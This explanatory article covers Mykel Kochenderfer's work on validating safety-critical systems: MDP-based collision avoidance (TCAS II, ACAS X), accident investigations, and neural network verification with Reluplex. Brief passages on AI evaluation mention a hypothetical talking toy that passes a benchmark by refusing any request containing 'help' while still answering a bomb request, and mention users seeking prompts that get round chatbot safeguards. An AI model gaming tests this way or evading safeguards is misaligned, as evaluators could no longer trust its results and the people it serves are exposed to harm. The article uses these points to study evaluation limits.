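# Mykel Kochenderfer on verifying and validating safety-critical autonomous systems

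## Who Kochenderfer is and what he says about AI safety

Mykel Kochenderfer is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University. He works on automated systems that must make decisions with incomplete knowledge of their surroundings, such as aircraft collision-avoidance equipment and self-driving car software. He designs these systems and studies how to determine whether they are safe enough before anyone relies on them. He now studies the same question for language models.

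Kochenderfer's Stanford University profile lists bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from Stanford, both in 2003, and a doctorate in informatics from the University of Edinburgh in 2006. He then went to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he worked on air traffic models and collision avoidance. That work led to ACAS X, now an international standard for equipment that warns of other aircraft and advises how to avoid them. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to his profile at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), where he is a senior fellow. He runs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and since 2018 has co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the similarly named San Francisco non-profit. He is also a third-generation pilot.

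On 1 January 2027 he will become co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which studies conflict, security and how states cooperate. He will hold the natural science seat alongside James Fearon, an expert on war between states, according to CISAC's November announcement, *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026).

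### The basic terms, with two aircraft

Suppose an airliner is flying level and a small plane is climbing towards its path. The airliner's computer can advise the pilot to climb or descend. In the field's terms, the computer is the agent, which takes in observations and picks actions. The environment is everything the agent does not control, including the small plane, the wind and the airliner's own pilot, who may respond late or ignore the advice. The agent observes the environment through a sensor, here a radio receiver that picks up the small plane's altitude and estimates its distance. Each decision changes what the sensor will pick up next. Collision-avoidance systems typically go through this loop once a second, Kochenderfer said on an Intel podcast, while a self-driving car may need a new decision every ten milliseconds.

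A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For the two aircraft, it might be that they must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. In a survey co-written with Kochenderfer, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) count any violation of the specification as a failure. Someone therefore has to write the specification before anyone can estimate how often the system fails.

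Verification means proving mathematically that a model of the aircraft and the computer meets the specification for every input the model allows. Validation is broader and means gathering evidence, by proof, simulation or flight trial, that the system will behave acceptably in the airspace where it will fly. A system can pass verification and still be unsafe. For example, the proof may assume that pilots respond within five seconds when some take ten.

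To design the computer's advice, engineers also need a model of the decision itself. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of

- a set of states $s$, here the positions and speeds of both aircraft;
- a set of actions $a$, here "climb", "descend" and "no advice";
- a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, which is negative for anything undesirable.

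"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Kochenderfer's lecture slides, *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014), the agent's objective is to maximise the sum of the rewards.

In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 5, since needless alerts disrupt flights and teach pilots to ignore the equipment. If the chance of collision is 1 in 1,000 with no action and 1 in 10,000 with a climb, the average penalty is 10 for doing nothing and 1 + 5 = 6 for climbing, so the computer should advise a climb. If the small plane is further away and doing nothing carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the average penalty is 1 for waiting and at least 5 for any alert, so the computer should wait.

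An MDP assumes that the agent knows the state, but often it does not. A single camera, for instance, measures the direction to the small plane much better than its distance. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only noisy measurements and must act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues used an MDP for sensors that locate the other aircraft precisely and a POMDP for less precise ones. They wanted a computer to generate the avoidance logic from these models, so that engineers would not have to hand-craft a new algorithm for every combination of sensor and aircraft.

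Engineers use the rewards in an MDP to design a strategy, then judge the result against the specification. A strategy that is optimal for a wrong model can still cause two aircraft to collide, so engineers still need to validate it separately after the optimisation.

### What he worries about

In Stanford HAI's May 2025 interview *The Evolution of Safety*, Kochenderfer said his latest textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, came from a worry that "we will become prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood." Eighteen months later he told CISAC much the same. By then he was also saying that AI could do things he would not have imagined possible five years earlier, and he had become concerned about how countries should coordinate when AI-related security incidents occur.

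In both interviews, Kochenderfer traces the trouble to people who deploy systems they have not checked. He does not discuss systems that pursue their own aims against their makers' wishes, a scenario that occupies much of the AI safety field. He complains that AI researchers mostly build systems and that few work on evaluating them rigorously. On a panel that Aerospace America reported, he went further and said that no well-established methods exist for validating AI, especially in larger autonomous aircraft that share the national airspace.

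Kochenderfer does not ask for perfect safety. He said on the Intel podcast that anyone who claims to have driven the probability of failure to zero is lying or has a poor model, because sensors fail and other people are unpredictable. An oncoming car on a two-lane road might swerve too late for the self-driving car to do anything about it. So engineers, regulators and users have to agree on which hazards the system must handle. They also have to trade safety against usefulness, since a car that stops whenever it meets another car is useless.

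Simulation is his main tool, and he is frank about its limits. Stanford HAI's *Transportation and AI* (2020), a podcast summary, reported that validation often requires billions of simulations. In 2025 he still described the usual practice as brute force, with huge numbers of runs needed to find even one failure. He told Stanford HAI that these runs "can only help build a safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. There is always another simulation to run, and the simulator may not include the thing that will go wrong. A crude simulator can make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

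Because of that gap, he wants deployment to widen in small steps. Nobody should build the Golden Gate Bridge as a first bridge, and a drone delivery company should fly over thinly populated areas for a long time before it tries New York. His usual example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which gathered experience in a few places, used it to correct its simulations and then expanded. The advice is sound for machines whose owners control where they operate, but it is harder to follow with a language model, which can reach users in every country on the day of release. A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

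### Whether aviation practice carries over to general AI

Kochenderfer likes to show visitors a model of the 1903 Wright Flyer and then one of an early airliner, built a few decades later. Flying became extremely safe through incremental progress, testing and some risk-taking, and he would like AI to follow. He acknowledges that the main difficulty is that the two fields involve very different kinds of safety. In aviation, safety means avoiding "metal hitting metal", while a chatbot should explain why flint struck with a knife makes a spark but refuse to explain in detail how to make a bomb. Two engineers with the same radar tracks will agree on whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, but they may well disagree about whether an answer on the chemistry of explosives was harmful, which may depend on who asked.

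Some researchers think much of aviation's approach can transfer to AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI, cites aviation as evidence that regulators can set numerical limits for very complex systems. A safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour. The paper also reports that nobody has traced a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software.

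A failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour is less useful as a model for AI than it looks, because testing alone could never establish it. If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. Getting that bound down to $10^{-9}$ would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Engineers instead reach such figures by combining what they know about the system's parts, redundancy and design.

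This is close to the complaint of Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, who defend applying safety cases to AI but think AI developers have done it badly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. But the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests turned up nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. They think a proper safety case for a language model would start before training. It would record, for example, whether the developer changed the training process to limit what the model could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. They add that if none of the actual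 techniques carry over, the success of safety cases in aviation is no reason to use them for AI.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, doubt that the classical safety case method can be applied to AI unchanged. An aircraft safety case starts from a precise specification, known failure modes and a design that stays fixed after certification. Developers of a large AI model discover what it can do after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice since the company assessed it. Lee and colleagues still use safety cases, but propose templates that developers would update as they learn more. Collision avoidance systems are also highly task-specific. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*,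 raise a related problem in law, where policymakers developed many of their tools for single-task AI and built in assumptions about what AI is.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Their examples are cars and drugs, but the argument would also apply to aircraft. A regulator can learn something about crashes at 30 km/h from a crash test at 50 km/h because force is mass times acceleration, and a slower crash involves less force. No comparable theory connects a language model's answer to one prompt with its answer to the next. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy's model can pass by refusing whatever contains that word, and then still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no benchmark,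 however large, can show how a deep learning model will behave later, and that high-risk uses should therefore need human approval.

That conclusion is too strong. If testers draw their test cases at random from the situations in which people will really use the system, they can use ordinary statistics to put a valid bound on the failure rate there, without a causal theory. The bound no longer holds if those situations change, and some chatbot users work hard to change them by searching for prompts that get round the safeguards. The small plane in the example, by contrast, is not being flown to expose a flaw in the airliner's software. Stanovsky and colleagues also dismiss mathematical proof, arguing that verifying even simple properties of a large language model is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and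 Kochenderfer and his co-authors have proved properties of collision-avoidance networks, though those are tiny compared with a language model.

The numerical side of aviation safety transfers badly wherever nobody can write the specification, but the institutional side depends much less on having one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what keeps scheduled flights safe, including advance approval of new design elements, tests with real human operators and mandatory reporting of accidents and major incidents. An AI regulator could require versions of all of these without a definition of harm as exact as that of a collision. Outside evaluators would also need more time. They rarely get more than a few weeks with an AI model, and often only days, while certification in aviation takes months.

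Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. Among the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 percent reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, which is presumably why the crashes do not count against the clean record of DO-178. On the panel that Aerospace America covered, Kochenderfer made the general point that companies are best placed to describe the limits of their own technology, but the engineers who develop a system should not be responsible for all of its validation. He added that regulators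 often lack the technical depth in-house at first and rely on universities and federally funded research centres.

At CISAC he wants to extend the comparison to international cooperation. He told CISAC that cooperation between countries, shared standards and the exchange of safety information have all mattered in aviation and nuclear technology, and that he wants to learn which lessons fit AI and what countries would have to do differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed in large part by private companies. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

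A 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, one of the reviewed works, bears directly on Kochenderfer's plan. Ding examined when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. Sharing more complex technology required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety may well be one of the harder cases, since a laboratory that explains in detail how its model got past a safeguard may be teaching others to do the same, whereas an airline that reports a near miss reveals little of military value.

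## Aircraft collision avoidance as a decision under uncertainty

The airliner in the earlier example would today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must have it as a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have both failed. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. ACAS X gives pilots much the same instructions, but for this system engineers describe the problem as a Markov decision process, and a computer works out the advice.

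### Why TCAS II was hard to improve

TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. When another aircraft looks threatening, the pilots first hear "Traffic, Traffic", a traffic advisory that tells them to look for the aircraft. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed. Pilots train to obey a resolution advisory at once, and not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

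*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the rules behind these instructions. The computer extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. TCAS II alerts the pilot if the time and the projected miss distance are both small. To choose an instruction, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of $g$. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough.

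TCAS II assumed a single pilot response, but real pilots vary a good deal more than that. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, Germany, and TCAS II instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The second crew followed TCAS II and also descended, and the aircraft collided. TCAS II could have prevented the collision by switching the second crew to a climb once the other aircraft was clearly descending, but its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later modified the system to handle that situation but kept the single assumed pilot response for all others.

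Each repair to the TCAS rules was slow. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues reported in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) that the rules had accumulated over many years, that nobody could justify some of them any longer, and that a correction in one place had caused unexpected effects elsewhere. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson reported in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013) that version 7.1 of TCAS II took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

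TCAS II also alerts too often. More than 80 percent of its recorded US alerts came during normal operations. About half came when two aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots kept watch by eye, which is legal and safe. Air traffic planners wanted to let aircraft fly closer together, which would have made the problem worse.

### How ACAS X works out its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement for TCAS II in 2009. Engineers start with a probabilistic model of an encounter between two aircraft. Each state includes variables such as their relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time left before a possible collision and the current advisory. The transition model assigns probabilities to a wide range of pilot reaction delays, whereas TCAS II assumes a delay of five seconds. The engineers divide the continuous range of positions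 and speeds into a grid of up to ten million states to make the calculation possible.

The engineers then set the penalties. As in the earlier example, they penalise an alert far less than a collision, though they also penalise any breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot limits, which they call a near mid-air collision. They add an extra penalty for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb.

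The computer finds the cheapest strategy by dynamic programming, a method that starts at the end of the problem and works backwards. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ when $k$ time steps remain before the possible collision. At $k=0$ the answer is known, since the aircraft have either collided or missed. For every earlier step,

$$V_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big],$$

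where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ and $T$ is the transition model. The computer works out the sum for each action, keeps the smallest total and records which action produced it.

In a simple example, a collision has a penalty of 1, an alert has a penalty of 0.01, and the possible collision is one step away. If waiting carries a 5 percent risk of collision and climbing a 1 percent risk, the average penalty is 0.05 for waiting and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for climbing, so the computer records "climb". If waiting carries a risk of only 1.5 percent, its average penalty is 0.015, which is lower than the 0.02 for climbing, so the computer records "no advice".

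Now go back one more step, to a state from which waiting leads to either of those two situations with equal probability. The expected cost of waiting is the average of 0.02 and 0.015, or 0.0175. Suppose that climbing immediately would leave a 0.9 percent risk, for a total cost of 0.019. Waiting is better, because half the time the pilots will need no alert, and the other half they can still climb a second later. If they never received an alert, their risk would be the average of 5 and 1.5 percent, or 3.25 percent. Under a simpler rule that compared 0.0325 with 0.019, they would wrongly climb at once. Some earlier researchers had proposed alerting on estimated collision probabilities in roughly this way. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought in 2010 that such methods might come close to the best strategy but would not find it.

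The computer-generated strategies follow the same reasoning. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it is sometimes best to wait briefly to see which ends up higher, because an early instruction might be unnecessary or in the wrong direction. TCAS II has no such delay, and the feature surprised many people who had worked on TCAS II for years. When an airliner is climbing and still slightly below another aircraft, with too little time to level off and pass underneath, the best advice is to keep climbing through the other aircraft's altitude.

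Kochenderfer and colleagues estimate that the two aircraft could take more paths than there are particles in the universe, too many to list. Dynamic programming avoids listing them because each step uses only the values computed in the previous step. The whole calculation took about ten minutes on an ordinary 2012 desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

The aircraft carries that table. Once a second, ACAS X uses new sensor measurements to update its estimate of both aircraft's positions and motion. The estimate is a set of weighted possible states, whereas TCAS II keeps only a single best guess. ACAS X looks up the cost of each action in those states, averages the costs by weight and chooses the action with the lowest average cost, which may be to issue no advisory. This is a shortcut compared with solving a full POMDP, because the average accounts for current sensor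 uncertainty but the table was calculated as if every later state would be known exactly.

A manufacturer can update the system by loading a new table without changing the code, and engineers can compute separate tables for different aircraft. The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xr for helicopters and ACAS Xu for large drones, whose table researchers later compressed into neural networks. But an engineer cannot look at a table of millions of numbers and see why the system recommends a given action. Kochenderfer and colleagues raised this as a certification problem in 2010, because regulators would have to trust the method that generated the table as well as test the table itself.

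### Simulated encounters and a mathematical check

Near mid-air collisions are so rare that recorded flights contain too few to measure how well a safety system works. Kochenderfer and his colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory therefore built encounter models. They used radar recordings to estimate how often different altitudes, speeds, climb rates and turns occur together and how these change from moment to moment, then generated new encounters by sampling at random from those statistics. The US model used for ACAS X is based on nine months of radar data and can generate millions of encounters. Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the system increased the risk.

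In the 2012 evaluation, the risk ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS II and 0.0480 for ACAS X, about 46 percent lower. The paper gives the improvement as 47 percent in one sentence and 54 percent in another. The 54 percent figure appears to be the share of the risk that remained, since 0.0480 is 54 percent of 0.0896. ACAS X also issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall, and 56 percent fewer when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart.

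On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, it issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS II. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The model assumed that aircraft might wander off course, so the system treated two airliners descending side by side as dangerous. Its advice was good for the modeled airspace, which differed slightly from the real one. The team added a separate table, ACAS Xo, for an aircraft that the pilot selects on a parallel approach, while the ordinary table still covers all other aircraft.

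Holland and colleagues describe adjusting the costs by hand in nine rounds over fifteen months. The first version reversed its own advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS II and brought the risk ratio down to 1.48 percent, against 3.60 percent for TCAS II. It also halved the near-collisions that the equipment itself causes, from 1.62 to 0.81 percent on the same scale. The costs were therefore settings that the engineers changed until experts found the behaviour acceptable, not measurements of how bad an alert or a reversal is, and ACAS X is "optimal" only for those settings. Human judgement still seems better applied to these costs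 than to thousands of interacting rules, because the team could state what it wanted and use a computer to work out the consequences.

The 2013 tests had two limitations. The alert counts came mostly from replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS II had alerted, which is a good way to find alerts that ACAS X would avoid but a poor way to find new ones that it would issue when TCAS II would not. The tests also gave pilots a standard response, and the team left more varied pilot behaviour to later work. The published improvement therefore does not measure how well ACAS X handles a crew that does the opposite of what the system advises, as a crew did at Überlingen. Later researchers used adaptive stress testing to look for rarer failures.

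Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015), a team outside Lincoln Laboratory, used proof instead of simulation in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They started from equations of motion, without using the table. They assumed that the other aircraft holds its course and vertical speed, and that the pilot responds to an advisory within a fixed delay and with at least a fixed acceleration. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which obeying it can never lead to a near mid-air collision, and proved the result with theorem-proving software. They then compared these safe regions with the table in a development version of ACAS X and found that in some states the table recommended an advisory they had not proved safe.

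Some of these conflicts are not defects, because ACAS X updates its advice once a second and may strengthen a weak advisory in time. The team later added a looser condition that accepts an advisory if a further one can still prevent the collision. The result still shows why a low average cost is no substitute for a proof. Dynamic programming does not forbid collisions outright, and it allows a small chance of one if avoiding it would take too many alerts. A proof under fixed assumptions can find the individual states where that happens, which a simulation of millions of typical encounters may never visit.

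### The Washington collision and the question of a mandate

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Wagner (2026) presented the findings on collision avoidance to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The jet's TCAS II gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. The system worked as designed, because it withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, to limit nuisance alerts near airports.

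Investigators then simulated the accident with ACAS Xa in the jet. The traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier, but ACAS Xa has the same low-altitude cut-offs as TCAS II, so the crew would still have had no instruction to climb or descend. The extra seconds would have helped only if the pilots had used them to find the helicopter in the dark. When they lowered the cut-off to 300 feet, the investigators found that the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. With a development version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter and the jet's TCAS II unchanged, the risk fell by more than half.

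Most of that benefit depends on a limit that people chose and that ACAS X inherited from its predecessor. Wagner gives no result for TCAS II with a 300-foot cut-off, so the simulation cannot separate the value of the new table from the value of the lower limit. The 90 percent figure also doesn't count the extra alerts that crews would hear on ordinary landings. In the NASA study *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) took pilots through illustrated scenarios by video call. The pilots unanimously favoured lower cut-offs, provided that nuisance alerts close to the ground did not rise significantly. A simulation like the one Holland and colleagues ran could test whether they would.

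In its February letter, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and to require operators to retrofit it to existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study lower cut-offs, mandate them if they prove safe, and require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once a standard for it exists. According to The Air Current, the FAA replied in May, agreeing to update the standards and saying this might include the alert altitudes, but it would not commit to requiring ACAS X until industry bodies had worked through those standards.

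Airlines will be slow to adopt ACAS Xa without a mandate. European authorities have approved it, but nobody had deployed it by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*. US rules will require it only on entirely new aircraft types, not on newly built or updated versions of existing ones. Cam Morast of ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, therefore expects ACAS Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040, at least 25 years after the FAA began the research. ACSS plans to certify the drone version in 2027 and the helicopter version around 2029.

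The bill now before Congress would do little to change this. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that congressional leaders announced a compromise on the act on 7 December 2026. It would require aircraft in much of US airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives the GPS positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots, by the end of 2031. ADS-B In does not tell pilots how to avoid a collision. The only ACAS X provision Walsh reports is a requirement that the FAA draw up a plan for advancing it. The House's earlier ALERT Act went further, with a rule requiring ACAS Xr on civilian helicopters around the busiest airports, according to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). Neither chamber has yet voted on the compromise.

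### Other decision problems

Kochenderfer set out the methods behind ACAS X in the textbook *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015), which includes collision avoidance among its applications. He followed it with *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), written with Tim Wheeler, and *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), with Wheeler and Kyle Wray. His group also released POMDPs.jl, free software in the Julia programming language that lets researchers define a decision problem once and try different solution methods on it. For self-driving cars, Maxime Bouton and colleagues combined reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with a precomputed check that removes any action whose probability of staying safe is too low. Jayesh Gupta and colleagues trained cooperating agents with one shared neural network, though each agent acts on its own observations. In mineral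 exploration, John Mern and Jef Caers treated the choice of where to drill next as a POMDP, since each borehole costs money and reveals only part of what lies underground.

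## Proving what a neural network controller will do

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, can advise a turn as well as a climb or descent. To choose a turn, it has to track where the other aircraft is, which way it is heading and how fast both aircraft are flying. Because of this, the table for turns that dynamic programming produces takes up hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on old ones. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

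### Compressing the table

The thinned table covers 120 million states. Seven variables describe each state: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each state the table holds five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

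Julian and his co-authors trained a neural network to reproduce these scores. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. Here the function is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

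The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first. The team therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others. The network then reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 percent under an ordinary penalty. Across all five advisories, it differed from the table in 2.02 percent of states.

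In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network blending smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps to the nearest one. But the network took 50 times as long to produce an answer, so the team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The small networks were as fast as the table but at first less safe, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47 for an updated table. Two changes to the training data brought their rate down to 1.45, although they still reversed their advice slightly more often than the table.

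These are averages over simulated flights. The large network gives different advice from the table in 2.02 percent of grid states, or about 2.4 million, and it also gives advice for the infinitely many states between grid points. Properties that engineers have established for the table may not hold for the network, so the network needs its own proof.

### How Reluplex works

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove properties of a neural network's behaviour. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, but the ACAS Xu networks have 300.

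Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a violation. The user specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and the program looks for an input in that range that produces the forbidden output. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds for all inputs in the range, including those nobody has simulated.

Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

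$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so $y$ is at most 2. That bound is correct but loose, because both units could output 1 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at once. Splitting on the sign of $x$ lowers the bound to 1. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

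Within each case everything is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can deal with it quickly. The trouble is the number of cases. With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$ of them, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex therefore puts off splitting. It starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same small network, by looking for an $x$ between 0 and 1 that gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1:

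1. Every value starts at zero. The output $y$ is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since $y$ is the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input is $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero, as it should.

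All constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found its answer without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times without reaching an answer. It also tightens the bounds on each value as it goes, which can make a split unnecessary. Suppose $y$ must be at least 1.1. Neither unit can output more than 1, so each must output at least 0.1, and both must have positive inputs. But the inputs are $x$ and $-x$, which can't both be positive, so no solution exists. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

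Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it isn't guaranteed to be quick. Katz and colleagues proved this by showing how to build any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, out of ReLUs. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ is a logical "or", because it equals 1 when at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise.

### The ACAS Xu properties in 2017 and now

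Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on 45 early prototype networks. Two of them required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder straight ahead. Reluplex proved each property on 42 networks, taking about eight hours for one and three and a half for the other. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks reported. The team decided that the fault was in the specification and that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, which may have been a turn.

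These run times are now out of date. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on the same ten properties and 45 networks, which make up 186 problems. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. The table compares Reluplex with one of the three, Vibecheck, on properties that each concern a single network.

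| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 seconds |
| If vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer | Counterexample in 1.5 seconds |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 11 hours | Counterexample in 1.3 seconds |

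Ladner and colleagues number the problems without naming the properties, so this comparison assumes they kept the original order. Their other results fit that assumption. If it is correct, the one property that Reluplex could neither prove nor refute was false. The counterexample Reluplex found, in the last row, was a case where the network disagreed with the original table. Engineers had already seen the discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

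Some of the speed-up comes from graphics processors, but the methods have also improved. The best tools bound each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(1+x)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any splitting. The tools compute bounds like these through the whole network and split only where the bounds are too loose.

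Verification tools can still fail on some networks. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties in a test on an image classifier with 138 million weights, though each property concerned changes to the pixels of one image. It solved only 38 of 60 image-classifier problems selected to cover a range of difficulty.

The Reluplex team rewrote the tool from scratch as Marabou, which has its own solver for linear constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the later version, which researchers have used for many kinds of network analysis. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Changliu Liu, Kochenderfer and others, sorts verification methods into three families. Reachability methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, as the interval bound on $y$ did. Optimisation methods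 turn the network into constraints and look for the worst value the output can take. Search methods divide the problem into cases. Most practical tools mix these methods, and Reluplex combines search with optimisation.

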